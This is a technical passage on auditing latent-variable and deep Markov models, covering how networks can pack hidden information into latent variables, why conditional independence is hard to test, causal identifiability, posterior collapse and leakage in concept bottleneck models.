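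A state with 8 values therefore passes at most 3 bits from past to future. If infection and kidney function each had 8 values, the pair would have 64 values and could pass up to 6 bits. *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics* (2016) similarly shows that individual measurements from two different days share no more information than the hidden states on those days do.

Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016) show in *Prediction with a Short Memory* that this bound limits how useful a long memory can be. If past and future share at most $M$ bits, the best predictor that uses only the last $\ell$ observations has an average error at most $M/\ell$ bits higher than one that uses the whole history. With 3 bits and a window of 30 days, that is 0.1 bits per day. They warn that average error can hide failures on the few occasions when an old fact matters. For example, a drug allergy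 that staff recorded in the first week could be decisive on a later day, even if it affects only that day.

No such limit applies when the number of states is infinite. *On Hidden Markov Processes with Infinite Excess Entropy* (Dębowski, 2012) gives examples in which past and future share infinitely many bits, although each observation has only finitely many possible values. A real number stored without noise can also hold unlimited information, because its digits can record a history of any length.

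### Packing a history into one number

Siegelmann and Sontag introduced a way to do this in the early 1990s, as part of a proof that recurrent networks can imitate any computer. Suppose each day has one yes-or-no observation $y_t$, such as whether the patient had a fever. Start with $z_0=0$ and update it every day by

$$z_t=\frac{z_{t-1}+2y_t+1}{4}.$$

In base 4, this shifts the existing digits one place to the right and puts a new digit in front, 3 for a fever and 1 for no fever. The digits therefore list the days from latest to earliest. The history fever, no fever, fever gives 0.75, then 0.4375, then 0.859375, which is 0.313 in base 4.

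*On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages* (2020) gives the formulas for reading the number. The latest observation, $y_t$, is $4z_t-2$ clipped to the range from 0 to 1. When $z_t$ is 0.859375, this gives 1, which means a fever. The formula $4z_t-2y_t-1$ then removes that digit to reach the previous day, and here it returns 0.4375.

The encoding uses only the digits 1 and 3 because the usual kind of neural network is a continuous function. In ordinary binary, numbers that start with 0 can come arbitrarily close to numbers that start with 1, so no continuous function can output the first digit correctly for all of them. Numbers whose first base-4 digit is 1 lie between 0.25 and 0.5, and those whose first digit is 3 lie between 0.75 and 1. The gap leaves room for the output to rise from 0 to 1. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows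 that ReLU networks only two units wide can extract and shift digits in this encoding.

We can now fit any distribution over yes-or-no sequences to the graph of a deep Markov model, with its arrows $z_{t-1}\to z_t\to x_t$:

1. The transition network decodes the whole history from $z_{t-1}$ and computes the probability of a fever today given that history.
2. The transition draws $y_t$ with that probability and puts the new digit in front to get $z_t$.
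3. The emission network reads the first digit of $z_t$ and outputs it as the observation $x_t$.

This transition has two possible outcomes, so a single Gaussian cannot represent it directly. A Gaussian model can come arbitrarily close with two latent components, one drawn at random each day and one that stores the history with almost no noise. Past and future are independent given the state, as the graph requires, but only because the state contains the entire past. The Markov property therefore does not rule out any pattern in the observations. This is an extreme case of a common situation. *Kernel Density Estimation-Based Markov Models with Hidden State* (2018) notes that data from a Markov hidden state usually do not fit a Markov model of any finite order.

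The network in step 1 might have to be enormous for an arbitrary distribution, but it can be small for rules that a short program can compute. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that a network four units wide, applied repeatedly, can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. These constructions do not show whether ordinary training would find such a solution.

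Computers also store numbers with finite precision. *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* (2026) states that $d$ numbers with $\tau$ bits each hold $d\tau$ bits. A standard 32-bit number has 24 significant binary digits, enough for about 12 days of this encoding. But the 50 latent numbers in the diabetes model of Krishnan and colleagues could hold up to 1,600 bits if each is a 32-bit number, and that limit is too loose to help an auditor.

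### A dose hidden in the infection variable

The same trick can defeat the claim that the dose affects the kidneys only through the infection. Suppose the antibiotic does harm the kidneys, so a model that represents the harm fits the data better. The infection network takes the dose as input, and the kidney network takes the infection.

Let the infection network round the severity to one decimal place and add a hundredth of the dose. A severity of 1.3 after a dose of 0.7 becomes

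$$I_2=1.3+0.01\times 0.7=1.307.$$

The kidney network can split this number into 1.3 and 0.007, multiply 0.007 by 100 to recover the dose, and lower kidney function accordingly. If a unit of infection raises the temperature by one degree, the hidden dose changes the predicted temperature by less than a hundredth of a degree, which is too little for a ward thermometer to show.

Every independence in the graph still holds. Given $I_2$ and $K_2$, the dose adds nothing to the forecast for $K_3$, because $I_2$ already contains the information about the dose. The developers' claim is true only of the variable named infection, not of the illness itself. The clinician's objection is only partly right about what the model can represent, because training could produce the toxic effect without the missing arrow. The graph still guarantees that the dose cannot affect creatinine before day three, whatever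 the weights.

Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing*, prove a general version of this. Take any three continuous variables $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ with bounded ranges, however strongly $X$ and $Y$ depend on each other given $Z$. By moving each value a tiny distance, we can make $X$ and $Y$ exactly independent given $Z$. Suppose each variable runs from 0 to 10. Their construction works as follows:

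1. Divide each range into 100 intervals of width 0.1. There are then 10,000 pairs of an $X$ interval and a $Y$ interval.
2. Divide each $Z$ interval into 10,000 cells of width 0.00001, one for each pair.
3. For each data point, keep its three intervals. Move $Z$ to a random place in the cell that matches the pair, and redraw $X$ and $Y$ at random within their own intervals.

No value moves by more than 0.1, yet the new $Z$ identifies the intervals of both $X$ and $Y$, so once $Z$ is known, neither gives any more information about the other. Independence given a real-valued variable therefore restricts the data very little unless something prevents such fine encoding. Neykov and colleagues rule it out by requiring the distributions of $X$ and $Y$ to change smoothly with $Z$. In the patient model, this would mean that the kidney network's output cannot change much when infection changes by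 0.01.

### How noise limits the hidden dose

Noise in the transition also makes fine encoding harder. Shaj Kumar (2024), in *Learning World Models With Hierarchical Temporal Abstractions*, describes a Gaussian state-space model in which this noise has a fixed covariance. If the dose moves the mean of the next day's infection with variance $s^2$, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, Shannon's formula for a Gaussian channel limits what the infection can reveal about the dose:

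$$\mathrm{MI}\le\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}\right)\ \text{bits}.$$

In the example, the dose is uniform between 0 and 1 and enters the infection after multiplication by 0.01, so $s^2$ is about 0.0000083.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Most that infection can reveal about the hidden dose |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.00002 bits |
| 0.01 | 0.06 bits |
| 0.001 | 1.6 bits |
| 0.0001 | 4.9 bits |

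Noise with a standard deviation of 0.6, the value used for the infection earlier, makes the hidden dose unrecoverable. For the infection to carry even one bit about the dose, the dose would have to shift it with a variance of at least 1.08, three times the noise variance. Shifts that large would also change the predicted temperatures, which would hurt the fit or at least be easy to notice.

A learned variance does not give this protection. In the deep Markov model, a network computes the variance, and training can reduce it wherever a more precise state improves the fit. An auditor who finds a noise level of 0.6 for typical patients must still check whether the level falls close to zero for other patients.

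Fixing the variance is not enough either, because the limit depends on the ratio of the variance of the means to $\sigma^2$. With $\sigma^2$ fixed at 1, the infection network can spread its means over thousands of units, and the temperature and kidney networks can scale them back down. If the means have a standard deviation of 1,000, the limit is about 10 bits.

A limit that holds for any weights requires both a minimum variance and a bound on the mean, and developers can build both into the last layer of the network. If the mean always lies between −3 and 3 and the variance never falls below 0.1, then $s^2$ is at most 9 and the infection can carry at most 3.25 bits from one day to the next. An auditor can confirm this from a few lines of code. But 3.25 bits could distinguish nine dose levels, and the limit doesn't distinguish between information about the illness and information about the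 drug.

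## Testing the graph against data and interventions

An auditor can check whether the model conforms to its graph by reading the code, whatever the networks' weights are. Checking whether the graph holds for real patients requires the hospital's records and doesn't involve the trained networks. If the graph leaves out an effect of today's dose on tomorrow's creatinine that exists in real patients, the graph is wrong, however well the model fits.

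### Claims that the records can refute

The records contain only doses, temperatures and creatinine levels. A claim about the graph is testable if it predicts something about these three variables, and we can derive these predictions using d-separation.

| Claim | Prediction about the records |
|---|---|
| The protocol draws each dose at random | The dose is independent of everything recorded up to that day |
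| No arrow from dose to kidney function | Today's dose is independent of tomorrow's creatinine |
| No arrow from kidney function to infection, and independent starting states | First-day creatinine is independent of temperature on every day |
| The dose affects the kidneys only through the infection | None beyond the delay of two days |
| Today's state contains everything in the past that matters for tomorrow | None |

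An auditor who tests for an association between today's dose and tomorrow's creatinine should not adjust for tomorrow's temperature. Tomorrow's temperature is downstream of tomorrow's infection, which is a collider, so adjusting for it would create an association even if the graph is right.

The prediction about first-day creatinine will probably fail, since a patient who arrives after several days of severe infection may already have damaged kidneys. The developers could add an arrow from infection to kidney function on the first day. But the graph would then no longer imply the prediction, and the developers could no longer use the records to test whether they were right to leave out the arrow from kidney function to infection.

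Data of this kind cannot test whether the dose acts on the kidneys only through the infection. Suppose the drug harms the kidneys directly, two days after the dose. A model with no arrow from dose to kidney function can still match the records through the digit packing described earlier, because nobody observes infection or kidney function and nothing restricts their networks. Developers could restrict the networks, for instance by setting a minimum noise level, but a poor fit might then mean only that the restriction is wrong.

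### Using the randomised doses

To test whether the dose on day 1 affects creatinine on day 2, an auditor can use the trial protocol in a conditional randomisation test:

1. Compute a statistic from the records, such as the size of the correlation between dose and next-day creatinine across patients.
2. Draw new doses from the protocol, keep the recorded creatinine levels, and compute the statistic again.
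3. Repeat this $B$ times, and let $m$ be the number of redraws whose statistic is at least as large as the real one.
4. Compute the p-value, $p=(1+m)/(B+1)$.

If 12 of 999 redraws give a correlation at least as large as the one in the real data, then $p=13/1000=0.013$, and the auditor rejects the independence implied by the missing arrow at the 5% level.

If the graph is right, the real doses are statistically indistinguishable from doses redrawn from the protocol. According to *Domain-Adapted Diffusion Models for Conditional Independence Testing* (2026), the rate of false rejections stays at or below the chosen level for any number of patients, provided the redraws come from the correct distribution. Randomisation supplies that distribution, and *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (2026) uses this fact to get valid p-values in experiments that treat different shares of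 people in different groups.

The doses can depend on the patient, as long as the rule is known. Suppose the hospital halves the maximum dose for patients whose first-day creatinine is above 2. Patients with weak kidneys then get smaller doses and still have high creatinine later, so dose and later creatinine would be associated even if the drug were harmless. Instead of comparing them directly, the auditor can redraw each patient's dose from the range the rule allows for that patient.

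Each test should use one dose per patient. Earlier doses may affect later creatinine through the infection, and redrawing all of a patient's doses at once would break this dependence, which the graph allows. For a ten-day trial, the auditor can run nine separate tests and count a p-value below $0.05/9\approx0.006$ in any of them as evidence against the graph.

A test may find no dependence because there are too few patients. With 400 patients and a true correlation of 0.1, a single test at the 5% level misses the correlation about half the time.

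### When the conditioning variable is continuous

Now suppose the hospital measures the infection directly with a daily bacterial count, which we can treat as exact. If the dose acts only through the infection, the dose on day 1 is independent of creatinine on day 3 given the counts on days 1 and 2. If the count were recorded only as high or low, the auditor could test this separately within each of the four combinations of the two days' counts. With a continuous count, no two patients have exactly the same values, so the auditor can't group them this way.

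Shah and Peters (2019), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that no test can fully overcome this problem. Suppose $Z$ is continuous, and a test of whether $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $Z$ is valid at the 5% level, meaning that it rejects at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which the independence holds. Then it also rejects at most 5% of the time for every distribution that has a density and in which the independence fails. The test is therefore no better at detecting dependence than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time. This is true at any sample size, even when all the variables have a bounded range.

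The proof uses digit packing to turn any dependent distribution into a conditionally independent one whose samples the test can't distinguish from the original's. If the test rejects the dependent distribution more than 5% of the time, it also rejects the conditionally independent one more than 5% of the time, so the test isn't valid at the 5% level.

*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of conditional independence that looks like dependence. Two measurements each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of $Z$ plus separate noise. They are independent given $Z$, but anyone who doesn't know to look at that digit will find them strongly dependent.

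Shah and Peters show that some dependent distributions differ from every conditionally independent one by at least 1/24 in the probability of some event, so the theorem does not mean that every dependent distribution is nearly independent. With enough data, a test could rule out any one conditionally independent distribution that resembles the dependent one, but there would always be others it could not rule out.

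Their simulation shows the problem without any hidden digits. They drew $Z$ from a standard Gaussian and set

$$X=f_a(Z)+\text{noise},\qquad Y=f_a(Z)+\text{noise},\qquad f_a(z)=e^{-z^2/2}\sin(az),$$

with separate noise for $X$ and $Y$. The two are independent given $Z$ for every $a$, but a larger $a$ makes the curve oscillate faster and so harder to learn. A test at the 5% level rejected too often at $a=6$ with 100 samples, at $a=12$ with 1,000, and at $a=18$ with 10,000. More data helped with any given curve, but a faster one could always defeat the test.

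The test in this simulation was their own, the generalised covariance measure. It predicts $X$ from $Z$ with one regression and $Y$ from $Z$ with another, and multiplies the two errors for each data point to get $R_i$. The statistic is

$$T=\frac{\sqrt n\,\bar R}{\mathrm{sd}(R)},$$

where $\bar R$ is the average of the $R_i$. If $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $Z$ and the regressions are good, $T$ is approximately standard Gaussian, so the test rejects when $|T|$ is above 1.96. If both regressions miss the same oscillations, their errors rise and fall together and look like dependence.

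The regressions must be accurate enough that the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than $1/n$. Suppose there are 10,000 patients and the noise has variance 1. If each regression has a mean squared error of 0.01, the errors can shift $T$ by up to $\sqrt{10{,}000}\times0.01=1$, which raises the false-rejection rate from 5% to as much as 17%. With mean squared errors of 0.001, the shift is at most 0.1 and hardly matters. Shah and Peters consider this requirement an improvement because statisticians know much more about judging regressions than assumptions on a whole joint distribution.

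The statistic can also miss real dependence because it averages over $Z$. If a drug raised creatinine in mild infections and lowered it equally in severe ones, the average could be zero. He and colleagues studied a more flexible family of tests that can detect such patterns by comparing errors at nearby values of $Z$, but the user has to choose how close those values must be. When they chose the distance that gave the most power, the test sometimes detected regression errors instead of real dependence. In one pair of experiments, it falsely rejected 21% of the time when the regressions and the dependence involved the same components of $Z$, and 10% of the time when they involved different ones.

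He and colleagues also proved that the regressions are the only difficulty for this family, because a valid test with power exists if the true conditional means are known. Collecting more test data without improving the regressions makes false rejections more common, because the regression errors contribute as much as before while the rejection threshold falls.

### Assumptions that restore power

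To test the infection claim usefully, an auditor must therefore assume something about the patients, for example that the distributions of dose and creatinine change smoothly with the bacterial count. Under smoothness assumptions like this, Neykov and colleagues worked out how small a departure from independence the best possible test can detect. If $X$ and $Y$ have only a few possible values each, the smallest detectable departure shrinks like $n^{-2/5}$, so halving it takes about 5.7 times as many patients. If both are continuous, halving it takes about 11 times as many at the lowest whole-number degree of smoothness in their analysis.

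*Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Chen, Hore and Barber, 2026) presents a simple test that relies on smoothness. The auditor groups patients with similar counts, shuffles the doses within each group, and compares the real data with the shuffled versions. Under the paper's smoothness conditions, using groups as small as pairs reduces power by at most a constant factor. The excess rate of false rejections depends on how much the distributions of dose and creatinine differ between patients in the same group.

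A clinician may find it easier to accept an assumption about direction, such as that a worse infection never makes high creatinine less likely. *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (Hore, Soloff and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of assumption. The auditor could pair a patient who had a mild infection and a large dose with one who had a worse infection on both days and a small dose. If only the infection matters, the patient with the milder infection should usually have the lower creatinine. The test randomly swaps creatinine levels within pairs and checks whether this order is reversed more often in the real data than in the swapped versions. It controls false rejections at any sample size and requires no smoothness assumption or tuning. But a rejection could also mean that the assumption about direction is wrong.

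The remaining option is to know the distribution of the dose given the counts. Randomisation does not supply it here, because the count on day 2 comes after the dose on day 1:

$$p(D_1\mid I_1,I_2)\;\propto\;p(D_1)\,p(I_2\mid I_1,D_1).$$

The protocol gives $p(D_1)$, but the auditor has to estimate the other factor, the real effect of the drug on the infection. If the drug works, patients whose infection improved more than expected probably received larger doses.

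Recent work focuses on this estimate. *Domain-Adapted Diffusion Models for Conditional Independence Testing* sets aside half the data to estimate the conditional distribution and shows that the estimation error controls excess false rejections. *CRT* (2026) extends the test to external and unlabelled data. In the hospital, records with doses and bacterial counts but no creatinine could help in the same way.

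Testing repeatedly as new patients arrive is even harder. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) reports that the impossibility result also applies to sequential tests, and that the error in an estimated distribution must stay too small to detect as data accumulate.

A real bacterial count would also contain measurement error. The dose would then still give information about the true infection after we condition on the count, so the test could reject the claim even if it is right.

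### Why a perfect fit does not settle the arrows

Even unlimited data from passive observation can leave the direction of an arrow open. Suppose two yes-or-no variables have these joint probabilities:

| | $Y=0$ | $Y=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X=0$ | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| $X=1$ | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Each variable equals 1 half the time. A model with the arrow $X\to Y$ gives the bottom-right cell as $p(X=1)\,p(Y=1\mid X=1)=0.5\times0.8=0.4$, and a model with the arrow $Y\to X$ gives the same value, $p(Y=1)\,p(X=1\mid Y=1)=0.5\times0.8=0.4$. The other three cells also agree, so both models fit perfectly.

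Suppose we set $X$ to 1, written $do(X=1)$. In the model, this replaces the conditional for $X$ with a constant and leaves the conditional for $Y$ unchanged. With $X\to Y$, the probability that $Y=1$ becomes 0.8. With $Y\to X$, setting $X$ does not affect $Y$, so the probability stays at 0.5.

Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same independences. This happens when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders whose parents are not connected to each other. In the patient graph, for example, we can reverse the arrow from infection to temperature on the first day without changing any independence. But a drug that only lowers the first day's temperature can change the infection only in the reversed graph. Reversing the same arrow on the second day would create a new collider, because the previous day's dose also points to infection. The reversed graph would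 then imply that the dose has no effect on the next day's temperature, which the trial can test.

### Neural causal models

Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Causal-Neural Connection* that flexible networks generally cannot learn the right causal structure from data, however much they have. In their neural causal models, a network computes each variable from its parents and random noise. Two variables with an unrecorded common cause share a noise input. Replacing a variable's network with a constant simulates an intervention on that variable.

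The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three kinds of question. In a hospital, for example, these could be how patients on a high dose tend to do, how patients would do if we gave them a high dose, and how a particular patient would have done on a different dose. Neural causal models can represent the correct answers to all three for any system with finitely many possible values. But under the causal hierarchy theorem, almost every system has another model that matches its observational data exactly and gives different answers about interventions. Xia and colleagues showed that this theorem still holds when every function in the model is a neural network, so larger networks and more observational data do not resolve the ambiguity.

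A correct causal graph can make it possible to compute the effects of interventions from observational data. For any given graph, Xia and colleagues proved that neural models can compute an effect from observational data in exactly the cases where classical causal analysis can. If no two variables have an unrecorded common cause, every effect is computable. The trained networks must follow the graph and reproduce the observational distribution, but they don't have to match the real mechanisms.

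To find out whether an effect can be computed from the data and the graph, an auditor can train two models that both follow the graph and fit the data. One is trained to make the predicted effect as high as possible, and the other to make it as low as possible. If the two predictions agree, the effect can be computed.

In the two-variable case with $X\to Y$ and no hidden cause, both models would give 0.8 for the probability that $Y=1$ after setting $X$ to 1. If the graph also allows a hidden common cause, that probability can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9. People with $X=1$ and $Y=1$ contribute 0.4. The data do not show what $Y$ would have been with $X=1$ for the half of people with $X=0$, so they can add anything from 0 to 0.5. Xia and colleagues tested the method on eight graphs, four with a computable effect and four without, and the simulations supported it.

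The method assumes the graph is correct. If the arrow were wrongly drawn as $Y\to X$, the two models would both give 0.5, and their agreement would not be evidence of whether the arrow is right.

In the patient model, infection and kidney function count as unrecorded causes. The effect of the dose on temperature and creatinine is still computable, because the protocol alone determines the dose. An auditor can check the model's predictions directly by comparing them with the outcomes of held-out patients who received high and low doses. (Interventions can also help to identify latent variables, which is a separate problem.)

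### The treatment query on health records

Krishnan and colleagues asked their deep Markov model what would have happened to diabetic patients without medication. The data covered 5,000 patients in three-month intervals, with eight anti-diabetic drugs as the treatments. The outcome was A1C, a blood test for diabetes. They proceeded as follows:

1. For each of 800 held-out patients, infer the latent state from the record up to the first prescription of metformin, the most common first drug.
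2. Simulate the patient's future with the drugs the patient actually received.
3. Simulate it again from the same state with all drugs set to zero.
4. Compare how often A1C is high in the two sets of simulations.

On average, simulated patients given medication had high A1C less often than those without it. Krishnan and colleagues concluded that the model had correctly identified the effect of the drugs. They described the result as a counterfactual, but it is closer to a prediction about two interventions for patients with the same history, because each simulated future has its own random draws.

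In their graph, each prescription may depend on the patient's whole recorded history. They did not model how doctors prescribe, because the data include both the prescriptions and the history. If the graph is right, this omission is legitimate and the effect of the drugs can in principle be computed. But the graph assumes that doctors base their decisions only on what is in the record.

A small example shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose half the patients have a severe form of the disease that doctors notice but do not record. Doctors treat 90% of the severe cases and 50% of the mild ones. The drug lowers the chance of high A1C from 80% to 60% in severe cases and from 40% to 20% in mild ones. As a result, 46% of treated patients and 47% of untreated patients have high A1C. A model that omits severity could fit these data perfectly and estimate a benefit of one percentage point,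 when the true benefit is twenty.

This is a realistic concern in the diabetes records, where A1C and glucose values were often missing, and not at random. Yet the prescribing model was left out on the grounds that the history is always observed. If a doctor saw a result that never reached the dataset, that result is a hidden common cause of the prescription and the later A1C.

The prediction is also harder because most of the patients were on medication, as Krishnan and colleagues note, which leaves few examples of what happens without it. If almost nobody with a given history went untreated, the simulation without drugs depends on how the transition network extrapolates, which the graph does not constrain.

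The result agrees with what doctors already knew about these drugs, but only on the direction of the effect. The paper does not compare the size of the effect with that found in a randomised trial. That comparison would be a much stronger test, because a trial's treated and untreated groups differ only by chance in factors the records leave out.

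## Measuring how much information each latent variable carries

A model can match the records and still use its latent variables badly. In the patient model, training might leave the infection variable with no effect on any measurement, or fill it with information about the dose and the patient's history. The arrows are the same in both cases, so to tell them apart an auditor has to measure how much information each latent variable carries in the trained model.

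### When a latent variable carries nothing

A latent variable carries no information about the data when its posterior equals its prior for every input. Researchers call this posterior collapse. If the variable for infection collapsed in a model of patients, someone with a temperature of 40°C would get the same estimate of infection as someone with no fever.

Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, proved that collapse occurs exactly when the likelihood does not depend on the latent variable. The proof needs only Bayes' rule. For fixed weights, data $x$ and a latent variable $z$,

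$$p(z\mid x)=\frac{p(z)\,p(x\mid z)}{p(x)}.$$

Suppose that $p(x\mid z)$ has the same value for every $z$. Averaging it over the prior changes nothing, so it equals $p(x)$. The two cancel, and the posterior equals the prior. For the other direction, suppose that the posterior equals the prior. Dividing both sides by $p(z)$ leaves $p(x\mid z)=p(x)$, so the likelihood is the same for every $z$ that the prior allows. (If the model has other latent variables, $p(x\mid z)$ is an average over them.)

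This proof does not rely on neural networks or the ELBO, so collapse can happen even in classical models with exact inference, such as Gaussian mixtures. A better inference network cannot undo it. An inference network can also make a variable look collapsed when it is not. In the earlier fever example, the model's exact posterior for the infection variable depended on the reading, but an inference network that always output the prior would have hidden that dependence.

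In practice the likelihood usually varies slightly with $z$, so the posterior ends up very close to the prior without matching it exactly.

### Two perfect fits with the same graph

Wang, Blei and Cunningham illustrate the theorem with a mixture much like the simplest structured variational autoencoder:

$$z\sim\text{uniform on }\{1,2\},\qquad w\mid z\sim\mathcal N(\mu_z,\Sigma_z),\qquad x\mid w\sim\mathcal N\big(f(w),\sigma^2 I\big).$$

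Here $z$ is the cluster, $w$ is a continuous latent variable, and $f$ is a network flexible enough to turn a Gaussian into any distribution. The data are 5,000 samples from a model of this form, with two well-separated clusters. Even so, at least two settings of the parameters reach the maximum likelihood.

In one setting, each fitted cluster matches a real one. Suppose the two clusters are centred at $w=-2$ and $w=2$, both with variance 1. A data point with $w=1.5$ then has odds of $e^{6}$, or about 400 to 1, of belonging to the second cluster, so $z$ is informative.

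In the other setting, both fitted clusters are the same standard Gaussian, and $f$ alone separates the data. With a one-dimensional $w$, for example, $f$ could map negative values to one real cluster and positive values to the other, so the sign of $w$ would carry the information about the real clusters. The model still generates the right distribution of data, so the likelihood is just as high. But $z=1$ and $z=2$ lead to the same distribution of $x$, and the posterior for $z$ is 50:50 for all 5,000 points.

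If the developers had named $z$ "bacterial or viral", the name could be right in the first setting but would mean nothing in the second. Both settings have the graph $z\to w\to x$, and no likelihood score can distinguish them.

A latent variable can collapse even when training goes well. Wang and colleagues also consider 5,000 samples from a single cluster. When a two-cluster model matches both of its clusters to that cluster, $z$ collapses because the data contain no second group.

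### Checking each variable

The quickest check is the divergence between the inference network's output and the prior, computed separately for each latent variable and averaged over patients. For a Gaussian output with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ and a standard Gaussian prior, the earlier formula for two Gaussians reduces to

$$\mathrm{KL}=\tfrac12\left(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\right).$$

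With the exact posterior in the fever example, this averages 0.35 nats (about half a bit) over patients, which equals the mutual information between the temperature and the infection. An average of 0.001 would mean that the estimate of infection hardly depends on the chart.

The divergence can overstate or understate how much information a latent variable carries. An inference network that outputs a mean of 3 and a variance of 1 for every patient has a divergence of 4.5, although its output carries no information about any of them. In a sequence model, if a patient's kidneys are stable, today's creatinine adds almost nothing to the transition network's prediction. The daily divergence is then close to zero, even when the kidney variable holds a lot of information from earlier days. The auditor should also check how much the estimates differ between patients.

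A more direct check changes the variable and observes the effect:

1. Infer the latent variables for a patient with a severe infection and a patient with a mild one.
2. Swap their infection values and leave everything else alone.
3. Recompute the log-probability of each patient's temperatures.
4. Repeat this for many pairs. Then set infection to its average for all patients and compute the log-probabilities again.

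If the log-probabilities barely change, the temperature network is not using the infection variable. Infection could still affect creatinine, so the auditor should repeat the test on the kidney transition. If the divergence is near zero but changing the infection variable by hand clearly changes the predicted temperature, the model uses the variable and the fault is in the inference network.

### World models that bypass or lose their latent variables

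Collapse also happens in large video models. A latent action model compresses the motion in a clip into a latent action, then regenerates the clip from its first frame and that latent action. In *World Models as Native Latent Action Models*, Li, Qiao and colleagues (2026) built one from a pretrained video generator. Their latent action has 32 vectors of 128 numbers each, which is ample capacity to describe a movement. But when they trained the model directly on the kind of video the generator had already learned, the generator could produce a plausible future from the first frame alone, and the latent action remained uninformative.

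They solved this by pairing each clip with an altered version that had the same first frame but different motion, such as a pause or a change of speed halfway through. Both clips used the same random noise, so only the latent action could account for the difference between them.

Random events cause a different problem. In *NashDreamer*, Holeček and Lisý (2026) argue that the training losses of DreamerV3, a later member of the Dreamer family of agents, can cause collapse in environments with chance events. One of these losses pulls the encoder's output towards the transition network's prediction by penalizing the divergence between them. No network can predict a fair coin toss, so an encoder that records the result adds $\ln 2\approx0.69$ to the divergence, which it can avoid by leaving the result out. They leave the problem open.

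A latent variable can also carry information when the model has observations but lose it when the model forecasts without them. Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, trained a recurrent state-space model in a driving simulator. They added a probe, a small network trained to detect an obstacle from the latent state. They evaluated the probe by AUC, the probability that it scores a random scene with an obstacle above a random scene without one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

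The probe reached an AUC of 0.85 on states inferred from camera images. The AUC fell to 0.79 after the transition network predicted one step ahead without images, and to 0.71 after 15 steps. The planner chooses actions using these predicted states, and it avoided none of the obstacles when it had no access to their true coordinates. It also had disagreement among five transition networks as a warning signal for uncertainty, but this signal scored only 0.52 as an obstacle detector.

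The evidence comes from a single training run. The probe was also trained only on inferred states, so part of the decline may occur because predicted states look different, even if they contain as much information. Kwon and colleagues reply that a fixed difference would cause one drop at the first step and no further decline. That is reasonable, but the difference could grow with every step. A probe trained on predicted states would be a cleaner test. In any case, an auditor who checks the patient model's infection variable only on complete charts could miss such a loss, and should run the same checks on forecasts.

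### Concept bottleneck models

Studying whether a variable carries too much information is easier when the data include the variable's true value, as in concept bottleneck models. Their graph is the chain input → concepts → label, with a neural network for each arrow. In a common test, the input is a photograph of a bird, the concepts are attributes such as wing colour, and the label is the species. Annotators have marked the attributes in the training data, so training can push each concept variable towards its true value. At test time, a user can inspect the predicted concepts and correct any that are wrong.

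By d-separation, the label is independent of the photograph given the concept variables. But these variables are a network's numerical outputs, and they can contain more information than the concepts they stand for. Researchers call this extra information "leakage".

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, with the tumour's grade as one of the concepts. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. Suppose the concept network gives these outputs for "high grade":

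| | Cancer has not spread | Cancer has spread |
|---|---|---|
| Low grade | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| High grade | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Rounding gives the right grade for every patient, so the concept looks perfect. But the exact values also reveal whether the cancer has spread, and the final network can use this to choose the treatment. Suppose a pathologist looks at a patient whose output is 0.90, confirms that the tumour is high grade, and sets the value to 1. Because 1 is closer to 0.99 than to 0.90, the model may switch to the treatment for cancer that has spread.

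The encoding works like the hidden dose in the infection variable, but here it is obvious why training would produce it, since the encoding improves the predicted labels.

### How to measure leakage

Parisini and colleagues distinguish two kinds of leakage. In label leakage, which they call concepts-task leakage, a concept variable $\hat c_i$ reveals more about the label $y$ than the true concept $c_i$ does. Their score for it is

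$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\max\left(0,\;\frac{\mathrm{MI}(\hat c_i;y)-\mathrm{MI}(c_i;y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

where $H$ is entropy, the average number of bits needed to state a value. In the biopsy example, suppose half the patients have cancer that has spread, whatever the grade, and this alone determines the treatment. The true grade then gives 0 bits about the treatment and the network's output gives 1 bit, so the score is 1, the highest possible.

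In interconcept leakage, two concept variables reveal more about each other than the true concepts do. To score it, Parisini and colleagues divide the mutual information of two variables by the geometric mean of their entropies, which gives a number $r$ between 0 and 1. The score is the amount by which $r$ for the predicted concepts exceeds $r$ for the true ones:

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij}=\max\big(0,\;r(\hat c_i,\hat c_j)-r(c_i,c_j)\big).$$

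For example, the grade variable might contain a copy of the tumour's size. This can help the model when its size prediction is poor. But if a pathologist corrects the size, the copy in the grade variable does not change.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, instead measure what the concept variables reveal about the label once all the true concepts are known:

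$$\mathrm{MI}(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c).$$

They estimate the two entropies by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together. This measure does not count a copied tumour size as leakage, since the true size is already known. It can also detect a fact that is split between two concept variables so that neither reveals it alone, which the average of the $\mathrm{CTL}_i$ would miss. In tests on synthetic data, the estimates generally fell as the true leakage fell. Some estimates were negative, which the true leakage cannot be, so an auditor shouldn't rely on small values.

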